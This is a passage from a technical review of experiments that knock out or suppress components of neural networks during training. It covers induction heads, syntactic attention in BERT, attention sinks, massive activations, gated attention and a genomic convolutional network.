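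*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used knock-outs to separate two forms of copying. Ordinary induction heads copy one token at a time, while "concept induction heads" copy the meaning of a whole word. Without its ordinary induction heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the concept heads had the opposite effect, making this a double dissociation. The model could still copy English words after either knock-out, because either route was enough. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. The results were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

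The evidence so far suggests that larger models can do many in-context tasks without their ordinary induction heads. But Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, an idea that knocking out heads in a finished model could not test. If they are right, induction heads would resemble the rats' motor cortex, which the rats needed to learn a skill but not to perform it.

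### Training with no reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX removes the incentive to form induction heads by leaving some tokens out of the loss. When a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the text, HAPAX leaves out the second token of the repeated pair. If "vintage cars" appears twice, the model still reads the second "cars", but its prediction of that word doesn't affect the loss. The loss is averaged over the remaining tokens as usual.

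The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens each, one normally and one with HAPAX. The mask excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66 percent lower. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a matching score above 80 percent at some point, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and it developed gradually.

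HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding it. The mask excludes any token that has already followed the current token in that text, so copying is always wrong on the tokens that count. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest matching scores in the HAPAX model made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the normal model.

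To check whether copying suffered only because fewer tokens counted toward the loss, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5 percent of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7 percent for the normal model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model. The choice of tokens therefore reduced copying, at least over the 5,000 steps of this control.

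### What the models could still learn from examples

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of picking one out of the question, with five examples per prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still appear in an example by chance. So they ran each task twice, once with ordinary examples and once with examples that left out the right answer. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

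| Tasks | Normal, ordinary examples | HAPAX, ordinary examples | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

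The two models did about equally well overall with ordinary examples, but the HAPAX model did better when the answer was kept out. Of the 28 tasks where the two differed significantly, it did better on 26. It started to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model. Weakening induction therefore neither prevented nor noticeably delayed this kind of in-context learning.

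A model that avoids repeating earlier answers has an advantage when the right answer is missing from the examples, so the HAPAX model's 7-point lead does not mean that it was better at learning tasks. This is clearest in a pair of larger, 2.8-billion-parameter models that judged whether a text was positive or negative. If the right answer is "positive" and no example may share it, all five examples are negative. The HAPAX model got 86.7 percent right in this setting but only 28.8 percent with ordinary examples, where both answers usually appear. It therefore seems to have been avoiding repetition much more than judging the text.

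The tasks on word forms and meanings are better evidence because the answer to one question is rarely the answer to another. Keeping the correct answer out of the prompt's examples made almost no difference. On forming the past tense, the HAPAX model scored 78.2 percent and the normal model 55.3 percent. Avoiding earlier answers may have prevented some mistakes, but it can't supply the right verb form. The HAPAX model also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so it was learning something from the prompt.

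The HAPAX model did worse, however, on tasks that require picking an answer out of the question. When asked for the first of three listed words, the normal model was right 94.9 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1 percent. HAPAX training also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, where repetition is common. After 5,000 steps, its loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for the one with random masking. Weakening induction during training thus greatly harmed text prediction and copying, but did little harm to average performance on the 34 tasks with ordinary examples.

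### How far the HAPAX result goes

Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues found that knocking them out reduced accuracy more than knocking out the heads with the highest matching scores. This counts against the idea that a model needs strong induction heads before it can form function-vector heads. It doesn't rule out a role for weak ones, because HAPAX did not eliminate induction.

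Some induction may be hard to avoid, because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a word, and later heads can build on their output. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so a few heads had a slight tendency towards induction from their random starting weights.

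A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded tokens that were only similar to a copy, such as the same word with or without a leading space. It masked 52.5 percent of the tokens and reduced copying by 89 percent. This time average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell, from 20.6 to 10.9 percent with ordinary examples and from 15.1 to 12.8 percent with the answer kept out. The stricter mask removes many tokens that have little to do with copying, so the drop may come from lost training signal rather than weaker induction. A random mask of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the random control matched only the milder version.

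The main comparison also used only one seed. Models trained from two more seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed the same broad pattern, with 8 and 9 strongly matching heads in the normal models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. The pair with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar results. On ordinary examples, the HAPAX model scored 25.2 percent and the normal model 23.0 percent. All these models are small by current standards and did poorly on many of the tasks, so they provide little evidence about harder kinds of in-context learning.

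HAPAX also made the model less sensitive to losing previous-token heads. In the normal model, removing the top two brought accuracy close to zero. In the HAPAX model, accuracy fell more gradually as Şahin and colleagues removed more of them. The different training signal produced a model that distributes in-context learning across more heads, so a researcher with only the normal model might wrongly conclude that in-context learning has to depend on just a couple.

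### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads during training instead of suppressing them. They mixed sequences of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. These snippets were common at first and gradually disappeared. Other models got sequences repeated in reverse, or a mixture of the two. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

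In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than they did when training used only natural text. The extra induction training made little difference to scores on standard tests with examples in the prompt. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. More induction therefore did not lead to more in-context learning, which agrees with the HAPAX result.

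Sabry and Belz then knocked out the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. In the billion-parameter model trained on natural text, the score on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5 percent, compared with 4.0 percent when random heads were removed. It fell by 14.5 percent in the model given repeated sequences and by 8.7 percent in the one given a mixture. The model trained on natural text had the largest drop at all three sizes. They suggest that early practice creates several heads that can each do the copying, so none is essential.

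That explanation is plausible for the smaller models but weaker for the largest. At a billion parameters, 12 of the heads Sabry and Belz selected in the model trained on natural text showed some induction, compared with 6 in the model given repeated sequences. Knocking out heads may have done less damage to the second model simply because it relied less on induction. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz also did not spare function-vector heads, so part of the damage may come from heads that do both jobs.

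### Penalising the attention pattern did not stop copying

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction with a penalty on the matching scores of all heads. When they computed the scores on random sequences, the model stopped matching on those sequences but kept matching on natural text. When they computed the scores on the training text, matching fell everywhere, yet the model still copied random sequences. It had learned to read the information from a neighbouring position, which the penalty did not cover.

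They also tried resetting any head whose matching score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this left about three times as many induction heads as normal training. As long as copying lowered the loss, training kept producing ways to copy. A low matching score doesn't prove that a model has stopped copying, so researchers who suppress an attention pattern also need to test the ability associated with it.

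### Attention between grammatically linked words

Two years earlier, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a penalty on attention to study grammar in BERT. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" to its adjective "ugly" and another to its verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

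Some evidence already suggested that BERT needs this structure. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which removing specialised heads did more damage than removing others. They also found that the structure appeared abruptly in training, during a steep drop in loss, and that grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. But among 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar or at predicting words.

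To test whether the structure mattered, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of γ(i, j) over all linked words i and j.

Here γ(i, j) is the highest attention from word i to word j in any head, plus the highest attention from j to i in any head. If the highest attention is 0.8 from "nests" to "builds" and 0.3 in the other direction, this pair contributes 1.1. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ encourages it. A separate program identified which words were linked.

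The grammar test consists of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
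|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppression throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar and left the models worse at predicting words, though they still scored above chance on grammar. The size of the grammar deficit is uncertain because, with only three seeds, the standard error at 300,000 steps was 5 points for both the normal and the suppressed models. By then, the suppressed models had almost caught up on a separate set of language tasks, averaging 0.73 after fine-tuning compared with 0.74 for the normal models.

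Models that trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, however, developed the structure sooner and more strongly after the penalty ended, and were slightly ahead after 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think the penalty encouraged the models to use more distant words, and that this helped them later. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps, so brief suppression sped up learning but didn't produce a better model in the end.

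The effect of removing the penalty depended heavily on timing. With the penalty in place, the loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, as the models learned to do without the structure. If the researchers removed the penalty well after that point, syntactic attention never surged as it usually does. Removing it during the drop produced the worst models. Early training can therefore commit a network to one way of solving a problem, and the network may not switch to another that becomes available later.

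### Needed for use or needed for learning

Chen and colleagues argue that knock-outs show at most whether a finished model needs a component when it runs, not whether it needed the component to learn. Even the first conclusion can be wrong. A structure that was useful early in training may become vestigial, but removing it could still do damage because other parts of the network have co-adapted with it. Chen and colleagues cite later research on class selectivity in image classifiers, which found that networks need selective units only briefly, early in training.

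Suppressing a structure throughout training does not show whether a model needs it for learning or for performing the task afterward, either. The suppressed BERT models lacked syntactic attention during both training and the grammar test. The experiment shows that the penalty interfered with grammar, but it does not show whether the models failed to learn the rules or were unable to bring together the words they needed to apply them.

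An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the structure form normally, then adding the penalty and continuing training. If grammar stayed intact after the structure had gone, the model would have needed the structure mainly for learning. A lasting collapse in grammar would suggest that the model still needed it. Chen and colleagues ran only the opposite sequence, suppressing the structure first and then training normally.

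### What else the penalty removes

Only attention moves information between words, so a penalty on attention between "nests" and "builds" discourages every use of that connection, not just its use by a specialised head. The drop in grammatical performance may show only that BERT needs to exchange information between linked words, not that it needs heads that specialise in grammatical relations.

The penalty doesn't completely block the connection. It counts only the strongest head in each direction, so many heads with weak attention incur no more penalty than one. Information can also travel in two steps through a third word. In "These patients do respect themselves", the grammatical links run from "patients" to "respect" and from "respect" to "themselves". The penalty doesn't apply to direct attention between "patients" and "themselves", although the model needs that connection to reject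 "himself". The BERT models evidently didn't fully use such workarounds, whereas the models that Şahin and colleagues penalised developed one that preserved copying.

Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may have reduced attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in the suppressed models, where the nearest words no longer received most of the attention and predictions from long stretches of text improved before predictions from short ones. A model that makes poor use of nearby words would probably do badly on grammar with or without specialised heads.

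Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely tied to the structure. But they note that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically, and that grammar improved only after the structure appeared, even when they changed when it appeared. This is good evidence that the two are connected, but we would expect the same order if both depended on the exchange of information between linked words.

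One control could penalise attention between words that are as far apart as the grammatically linked pairs but not linked themselves. If the model's grammatical performance fell just as much, the cause would be the loss of local information. Another control could keep the total attention between linked words unchanged but spread it evenly over the heads, which would remove the specialisation and keep the connection. Without such tests, the result is stronger evidence that BERT needs attention between linked words than that it needs specialised heads.

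### Why both results can hold

Each structure mattered for the job it does directly. Models with weakened induction were bad at copying, and models with suppressed syntactic attention were bad at grammar. The outcomes look opposite because Şahin and colleagues were mainly interested in how well models learn tasks whose answers can't be copied, an ability that induction heads were only suspected of supporting. Function-vector heads provided another way to do those tasks. BERT developed no equally good replacement for attention between syntactically linked words, at least within 300,000 steps.

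The methods of suppression also differed. HAPAX changed what the model gained from copying but did not restrict where heads could attend, so training could still build other mechanisms from the same components. The penalty on BERT restricted attention between the words whose relationship the grammar test measures. A mask like the one in HAPAX would be hard to use for studying grammar, because most words are easier to predict from the words they are grammatically linked to, and masking every word that such links help predict would leave very little to train on.

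## Attention sinks and massive activations

In many language models, attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It usually carries a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest, and setting these to zero can destroy a model's ability to predict text. Yet when researchers trained new models whose heads had another way to output nothing, the sinks mostly disappeared, and some of these models predicted text better than ordinary ones.

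### Why heads attend to the first token

An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can see. The match between query and key gives each visible token a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all visible tokens k).

The head also computes a value vector from each token, and its output is the weighted sum of these vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head has to put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant.

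Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, none of them relevant, and all have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token instead has a score of 7, it gets a weight of 0.92, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.08. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The first token is convenient for this purpose because every later token can attend to it.

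*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two such heads that other researchers found. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles. The value vectors also fit the explanation. In an ordinary 350-million-parameter model that Wang (2026) trained for *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the heads gave the first token 11 percent of their attention, and that token's value vectors were only 36 percent as long as those of later tokens.

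### A few enormous activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the residual stream of several models. They call an activation massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations in a text, always in the same two dimensions of the stream, and they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median activation is 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in the second layer and stay almost constant until near the end of the network.

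Normalization links these activations to the sink. LLaMA2 divides each token's activations by their root mean square before every attention layer. If two of a token's 4,096 activations are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are around 0.2, the root mean square is about 47. The two large activations become 55 and 32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. This removes almost everything that distinguishes one first token from another, so the later heads always receive nearly the same vector.

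*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how massive activations lead to attention sinks. A few early MLP layers strongly amplify certain tokens, and the residual stream carries the resulting large values forward. After normalization, these tokens have nearly the same key in every text. A head has a sink when its queries match that key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens.

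### Setting them to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues knocked out the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They set the activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 other texts. The table gives the perplexity on three collections of text.

| Model and text | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
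| LLaMA2-7B, WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, C4 | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
| LLaMA2-7B, PG-19 | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
| LLaMA2-13B, WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, C4 | 7.22 | 5,526 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA2-13B, PG-19 | 7.16 | 4,759 | 7.16 |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The network therefore depends on the massive activations, but not on information in their exact values, since replacing them with a constant works just as well. In Li and Janson's terms, losing the information does almost no damage, and nearly all the damage comes from using zero as the replacement. The finches' Nif is similar. The song circuit needed its steady input, even though in the simulation that input carried no information about the song.

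The network depends on a constant at particular tokens. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages at the same tokens, so the first full stop, for example, still stood out from other tokens. They also found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the output of attention at every position and for very different texts. This acts like a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds to its result regardless of the input.

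Some models depend less on the constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models, with the usual marker at the start of each text. On WikiText, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B. But perplexity rose only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B, and it stayed at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. Setting the activations to their averages instead barely changed perplexity on WikiText in any of the models.

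Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which models the knock-out would damage. The damage tended to be worse in models whose activations rose sharply in the first few layers and then stayed constant. In Falcon-2-11B, which showed little damage, the activations grow in several steps through the middle layers. Since the knock-out happens only once, later layers in such a model may restore the large values. If so, minor damage from the knock-out would not mean that the model can work without them.

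### Super weights

The damage can come from an even smaller change. Yu and colleagues traced the large activations to single parameters, which they named super weights, in the output matrices of MLP layers. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the knock-out in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues published. Zeroing one of the roughly seven billion weights in Mistral-7B made perplexity infinite and reduced accuracy on a four-choice test from 80.3 to 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951.

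Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing two weights had no measurable effect in five other models, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause spikes in the activations. The five null results therefore show that a large weight need not be a super weight, but these models may still have super weights elsewhere. Two of the five, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed the models' massive activations. Some weights must produce those activations, and the search by size may well have missed those weights.

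A weight's importance in a finished network is also weak evidence of how useful it is to train. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 61 to 26 percent. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix raised it to 64 percent, though they ran this control with only one seed.

These experiments don't measure how much worse a network would perform if it were trained without a super weight, but the difference would probably be small. A network trained with that one weight held at zero could use its billions of other weights to produce the same spike, much as the two-unit network could put all its weight on the remaining unit.

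### Training with a gate

A larger change is to train models that have no need for a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the output of each attention head:

gated output = head's output × σ(xW).

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 turns the head off for that token, regardless of which tokens the head attends to. The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. The models had 15 billion parameters in total and were trained on 400 billion tokens.

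The gate lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. That is a 0.045 reduction in loss, so the model appears to do better when trained without the sink. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A simpler gate with one number per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792.

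Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They made the MLPs narrower to compensate for the gate. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it.

However, other versions of the gate show that it does more than remove the sink. "Largest activation" is the maximum activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

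| Gate in the 15-billion-parameter model | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| The same, but never below one half | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

A gate that can't go below one half leaves the sink almost unchanged, yet it produces nearly half of the 0.045 improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's nonlinearity, which makes the attention layer more expressive. The absence of a sink therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

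The gate on the value vectors removes most of the massive activations but leaves a large attention sink, so a model can have a sink without massive activations.

Some of the benefit also comes from easier training. In one comparison of 48-layer models, the one without a gate failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated one did slightly better than it had at a lower rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors. The gate also helped when they extended the models to texts longer than those in training. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one scored 31.7, although their scores had been almost equal at 32,000 tokens before the models were extended.

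### Other ways to attend to nothing

Sun and colleagues had already tried a smaller change in GPT-2. They gave each head an extra key and value that are the same for every text, so the head could get its constant without using a real token. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as a standard GPT-2. Training without massive activations therefore did no measured harm, while zeroing them had done severe harm in a different model. But when Owen and colleagues zeroed them in a standard GPT-2, perplexity changed by less than 1 percent. They also found that the extra key and value do not remove massive activations in every design.

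Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax itself. In their version,

weight of token j = max(exp(s_j) − 1, 0) / (sum of |exp(s_k) − 1| over all visible tokens k).

A token with a negative score gets no weight, but it still adds to the denominator. If two tokens score 2 and −1, their weights are 0.91 and 0. If they score −1 and −2, both weights are 0 and the head outputs zero.

Zuhri and colleagues trained models with softmax and with Softpick at two sizes. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average. At 340 million parameters, 63 percent of heads had a sink with softmax and none with Softpick, and the final losses differed by only 0.004. At 1.8 billion parameters, the Softpick model again had no sinks, but its loss was 0.12 higher than the softmax model's.

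Softpick also changes how heads learn, so the larger model's higher loss doesn't show that it needed sinks. By the end of training, 21 percent of the larger model's heads and 9 percent of the smaller model's were "dead", meaning that they output almost nothing on at least 95 percent of tokens. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that dead heads reduce the model's capacity and that, in long texts, the many tokens with negative scores make the weights of relevant tokens too small. They trained the Softpick models with the same settings as the softmax models, so other settings might reduce the gap in loss.

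Zeroing some heads that looked dead raised the smaller model's perplexity on WikiText from 26 to 65, presumably because those heads were active on a few tokens. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models keep softmax but add one learned number per head, b, to the calculation:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(s_k) over all visible tokens k).

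The new term behaves like an invisible token with a value vector of zero. The weights of the real tokens now sum to less than one, and the invisible token gets the rest. Wang measured where attention goes in gpt-oss-20b. Half of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and these give the invisible token 48 percent of their attention and the first token 0.3 percent. The layers that can attend to the whole text give the invisible token 34 percent. Six of these twelve layers still give the first token 9 to 17 percent, but its value vectors there are at least as long as usual, so the heads seem to be using it as content.

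Every gpt-oss model has the extra term, so Wang also trained small models that differed only in their attention. At 350 million parameters, the term reduced attention on the first token from 11 to 0.7 percent, and the invisible token received 53 percent. The loss improved by an average of 0.010 over three seeds, but one seed accounted for most of this. At 10 million parameters, the loss improved more, by 0.019, although the invisible token received only 12 percent of the attention. Wang's explanation is that larger models get better at using the first token to do nothing, so a built-in alternative helps them less.

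### A proof that sinks are necessary

Ran-Milo's proof seems to contradict these results. It concerns a simple task on a sequence that starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of all the tokens since the marker, including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

The argument for a single attention layer goes as follows:

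- Suppose the model gives ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention at positions where it should output zero.
- Its output there can be close to zero only if the value vectors of those tokens are close to zero.
- But the model uses the same value vectors at the trigger, where it has to report the tokens' average. If they are close to zero, two sequences with different averages lead to nearly the same output, and at least one output is wrong.
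- The model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the marker, which has no content to report and can safely have a value vector of zero.

The theorem applies to networks that consist only of softmax attention, with one head per layer and no MLPs. It also assumes that the content of the tokens is random and varies continuously, and that the model's error is very small even in the worst case. With one layer, the sink appears with high probability at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. The proof shows that a sink can be more than an accident of training, but it doesn't show that language models must have sinks, because they have MLPs and a residual stream and need not output exact zeros.

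The proof also depends on the form of attention. Ran-Milo shows that a layer can solve the same task with no attention on the marker if it sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The proof also doesn't apply to Softpick or the extra term in gpt-oss, because the weights of the real tokens can all be close to zero. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the weights still sum to one, but the gate can multiply the result by almost zero. An output of zero then doesn't imply value vectors of zero, so the second step of the proof fails. Ran-Milo says that the theorem does not cover gated models.

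So a sink can be necessary in one architecture but not in another. A gate that can't close, and so can't turn a head off, leaves the sink in place, even though it has the same position and number of parameters as the gate that removes the sink. This is good evidence that the sink serves to turn heads off.

### Were these models trained without the component?

Whether the gated models and the models with an extra term were trained without the component depends on whether the component is heavy attention on the first token or a head's ability to output nothing. They were trained almost entirely without that heavy attention, but they had the ability from the start in another form. Wang takes the second view and treats the sink, the extra term and a gate controlled by the query as three mechanisms for outputting nothing.

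The small losses from training without a first-token sink therefore show that the first token is replaceable, but not how much a model would lose if its heads could never turn off. The zebrafish mutants raise the same problem, though their replacement proteins arose naturally, whereas researchers built the replacement into these models. Researchers could knock out the replacement, for example by fixing every gate in a trained model at its average value. If perplexity rose sharply, the model would still depend on turning heads off for particular tokens. To measure how much a model loses when it is trained without the ability to turn heads off, researchers would have to train a softmax model with no gate or extra term and stop it from using any real token as a sink. A penalty on the first token alone might only move the sink to the next one.

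Another approach is to remove the need to turn heads off. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained softmax models of about a million parameters to find a value hidden in a text. When the loss covered every token, the heads gave the first token 32 percent of their attention on average, though the three seeds ranged from 9 to 46 percent. When the loss covered only the final answer, the average was 5 percent. Heads that don't have to produce something useful at every position apparently need a sink less. Both versions found the value about equally often, but only about a third of the time, and picking a value from the text at random would have been right a quarter of the time, so the result may not hold for models that have learned their task well.

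## Long-range blocks in a convolutional network

The knock-outs and training runs for attention sinks mostly used different models, so their results are hard to compare. Tian did both on the same blocks of a small convolutional network, with the same data and seeds. Knocking out the blocks lowered accuracy 8 to 16 times as much as training without them. When Tian changed only how the network's normalization layers compute their averages, the two drops were nearly equal.

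### Labelling a genome

People of mixed ancestry have chromosomes made of segments from different populations, and local ancestry inference identifies which population each segment came from. Researchers use it to locate genes linked to disease and to study population history, according to *Sparse haplotype-based fine-scale local ancestry inference at scale reveals recent selection*. The segments are long if the populations mixed recently, because recombination breaks them up further each generation, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*.

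Tian simulated two populations that mixed 30 generations ago. The network reads a sequence of 4,096 positions and assigns each position to one of the populations. The label switches only 0.29 times per sequence on average, so about three quarters of the sequences have only one label.

For each position, the network receives the observed genetic variant, its frequency in each population, and a number for how strongly the variant indicates one population over the other. If the two frequencies are similar, a single position provides little evidence, so the network has to combine many. Tian set the difficulty through F_ST, a measure of how much the populations' variant frequencies differ, which ranged from 0.24 for the easiest task to 0.01 for the hardest.

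### Nine blocks and their reach

The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect an output through the convolutions. In Tian's network, the first filter covers five neighbouring positions. Nine blocks follow, each with a filter that also reads five positions, but spaced further apart in each block. The spacing doubles from 1 in the first block to 256 in the ninth. A filter with spacing d widens the receptive field by 4d positions, so after k blocks,

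receptive field = 5 + 4(1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹).

One block gives a receptive field of 9 positions, and all nine give 2,049. The long-range blocks are the eight after the first.

As in a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so Tian could knock out a block by skipping it. Removing one block at a time would have revealed little. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer image classifier of this type. Performance barely changed, except for a modest drop when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a network whose layers don't add their output to their input, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

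Tian therefore removed all eight long-range blocks together, which left a network with one block. Tian also trained networks of that design from scratch, so the networks from the two experiments have the same architecture and differ only in their weights.

Averaged over five levels of difficulty, knocking out the long-range blocks lowered accuracy by 35.11 percentage points, while training without them lowered it by 4.23 points, a ratio of 8.3. At an F_ST of 0.038, for example, the full network labelled 96.1 percent of positions correctly. The network trained with one block got 91.6 percent right, while the full network with its long-range blocks knocked out got about 55 percent, not much better than guessing.

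Tian repeated the experiments on real haplotypes from people of European and Gujarati Indian ancestry. A haplotype is the sequence of variants on one copy of a chromosome. Tian spliced the haplotypes into mixed sequences so that the correct labels were known. Performance dropped by 0.2919 when the long-range blocks were knocked out and by 0.0181 when the network was retrained without them, a ratio of 16.1.

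### How a nine-position network sees the whole sequence

Nine positions don't contain enough evidence for 91.6 percent accuracy. The network gets the rest of the evidence through its normalization layers. Tian's main network uses group normalization, which Wu and He introduced in *Group Normalization* (2018). A channel is one filter's output at every position. Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and computes one mean and one standard deviation per group over the whole sequence.

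Suppose a group has two channels. At each position, the first channel's value averages +0.04 if the label is A and −0.04 if it is B, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The second channel is 0 everywhere.

- Guessing from the sign of the evidence at one position is right 51.6 percent of the time. Averaging nine positions raises this to 54.8 percent.
- If the whole sequence has one label, averaging all 4,096 positions reduces the noise to 1/64, or about 0.016. The sign of the average is then right 99.5 percent of the time.
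- The group's mean is half the average of the first channel, or about +0.02 for A and −0.02 for B. The layer subtracts this mean from both channels.
- The second channel now holds about −0.02 at every position for A and +0.02 for B, before the division by the standard deviation. The next layer can read the label from it at any position.

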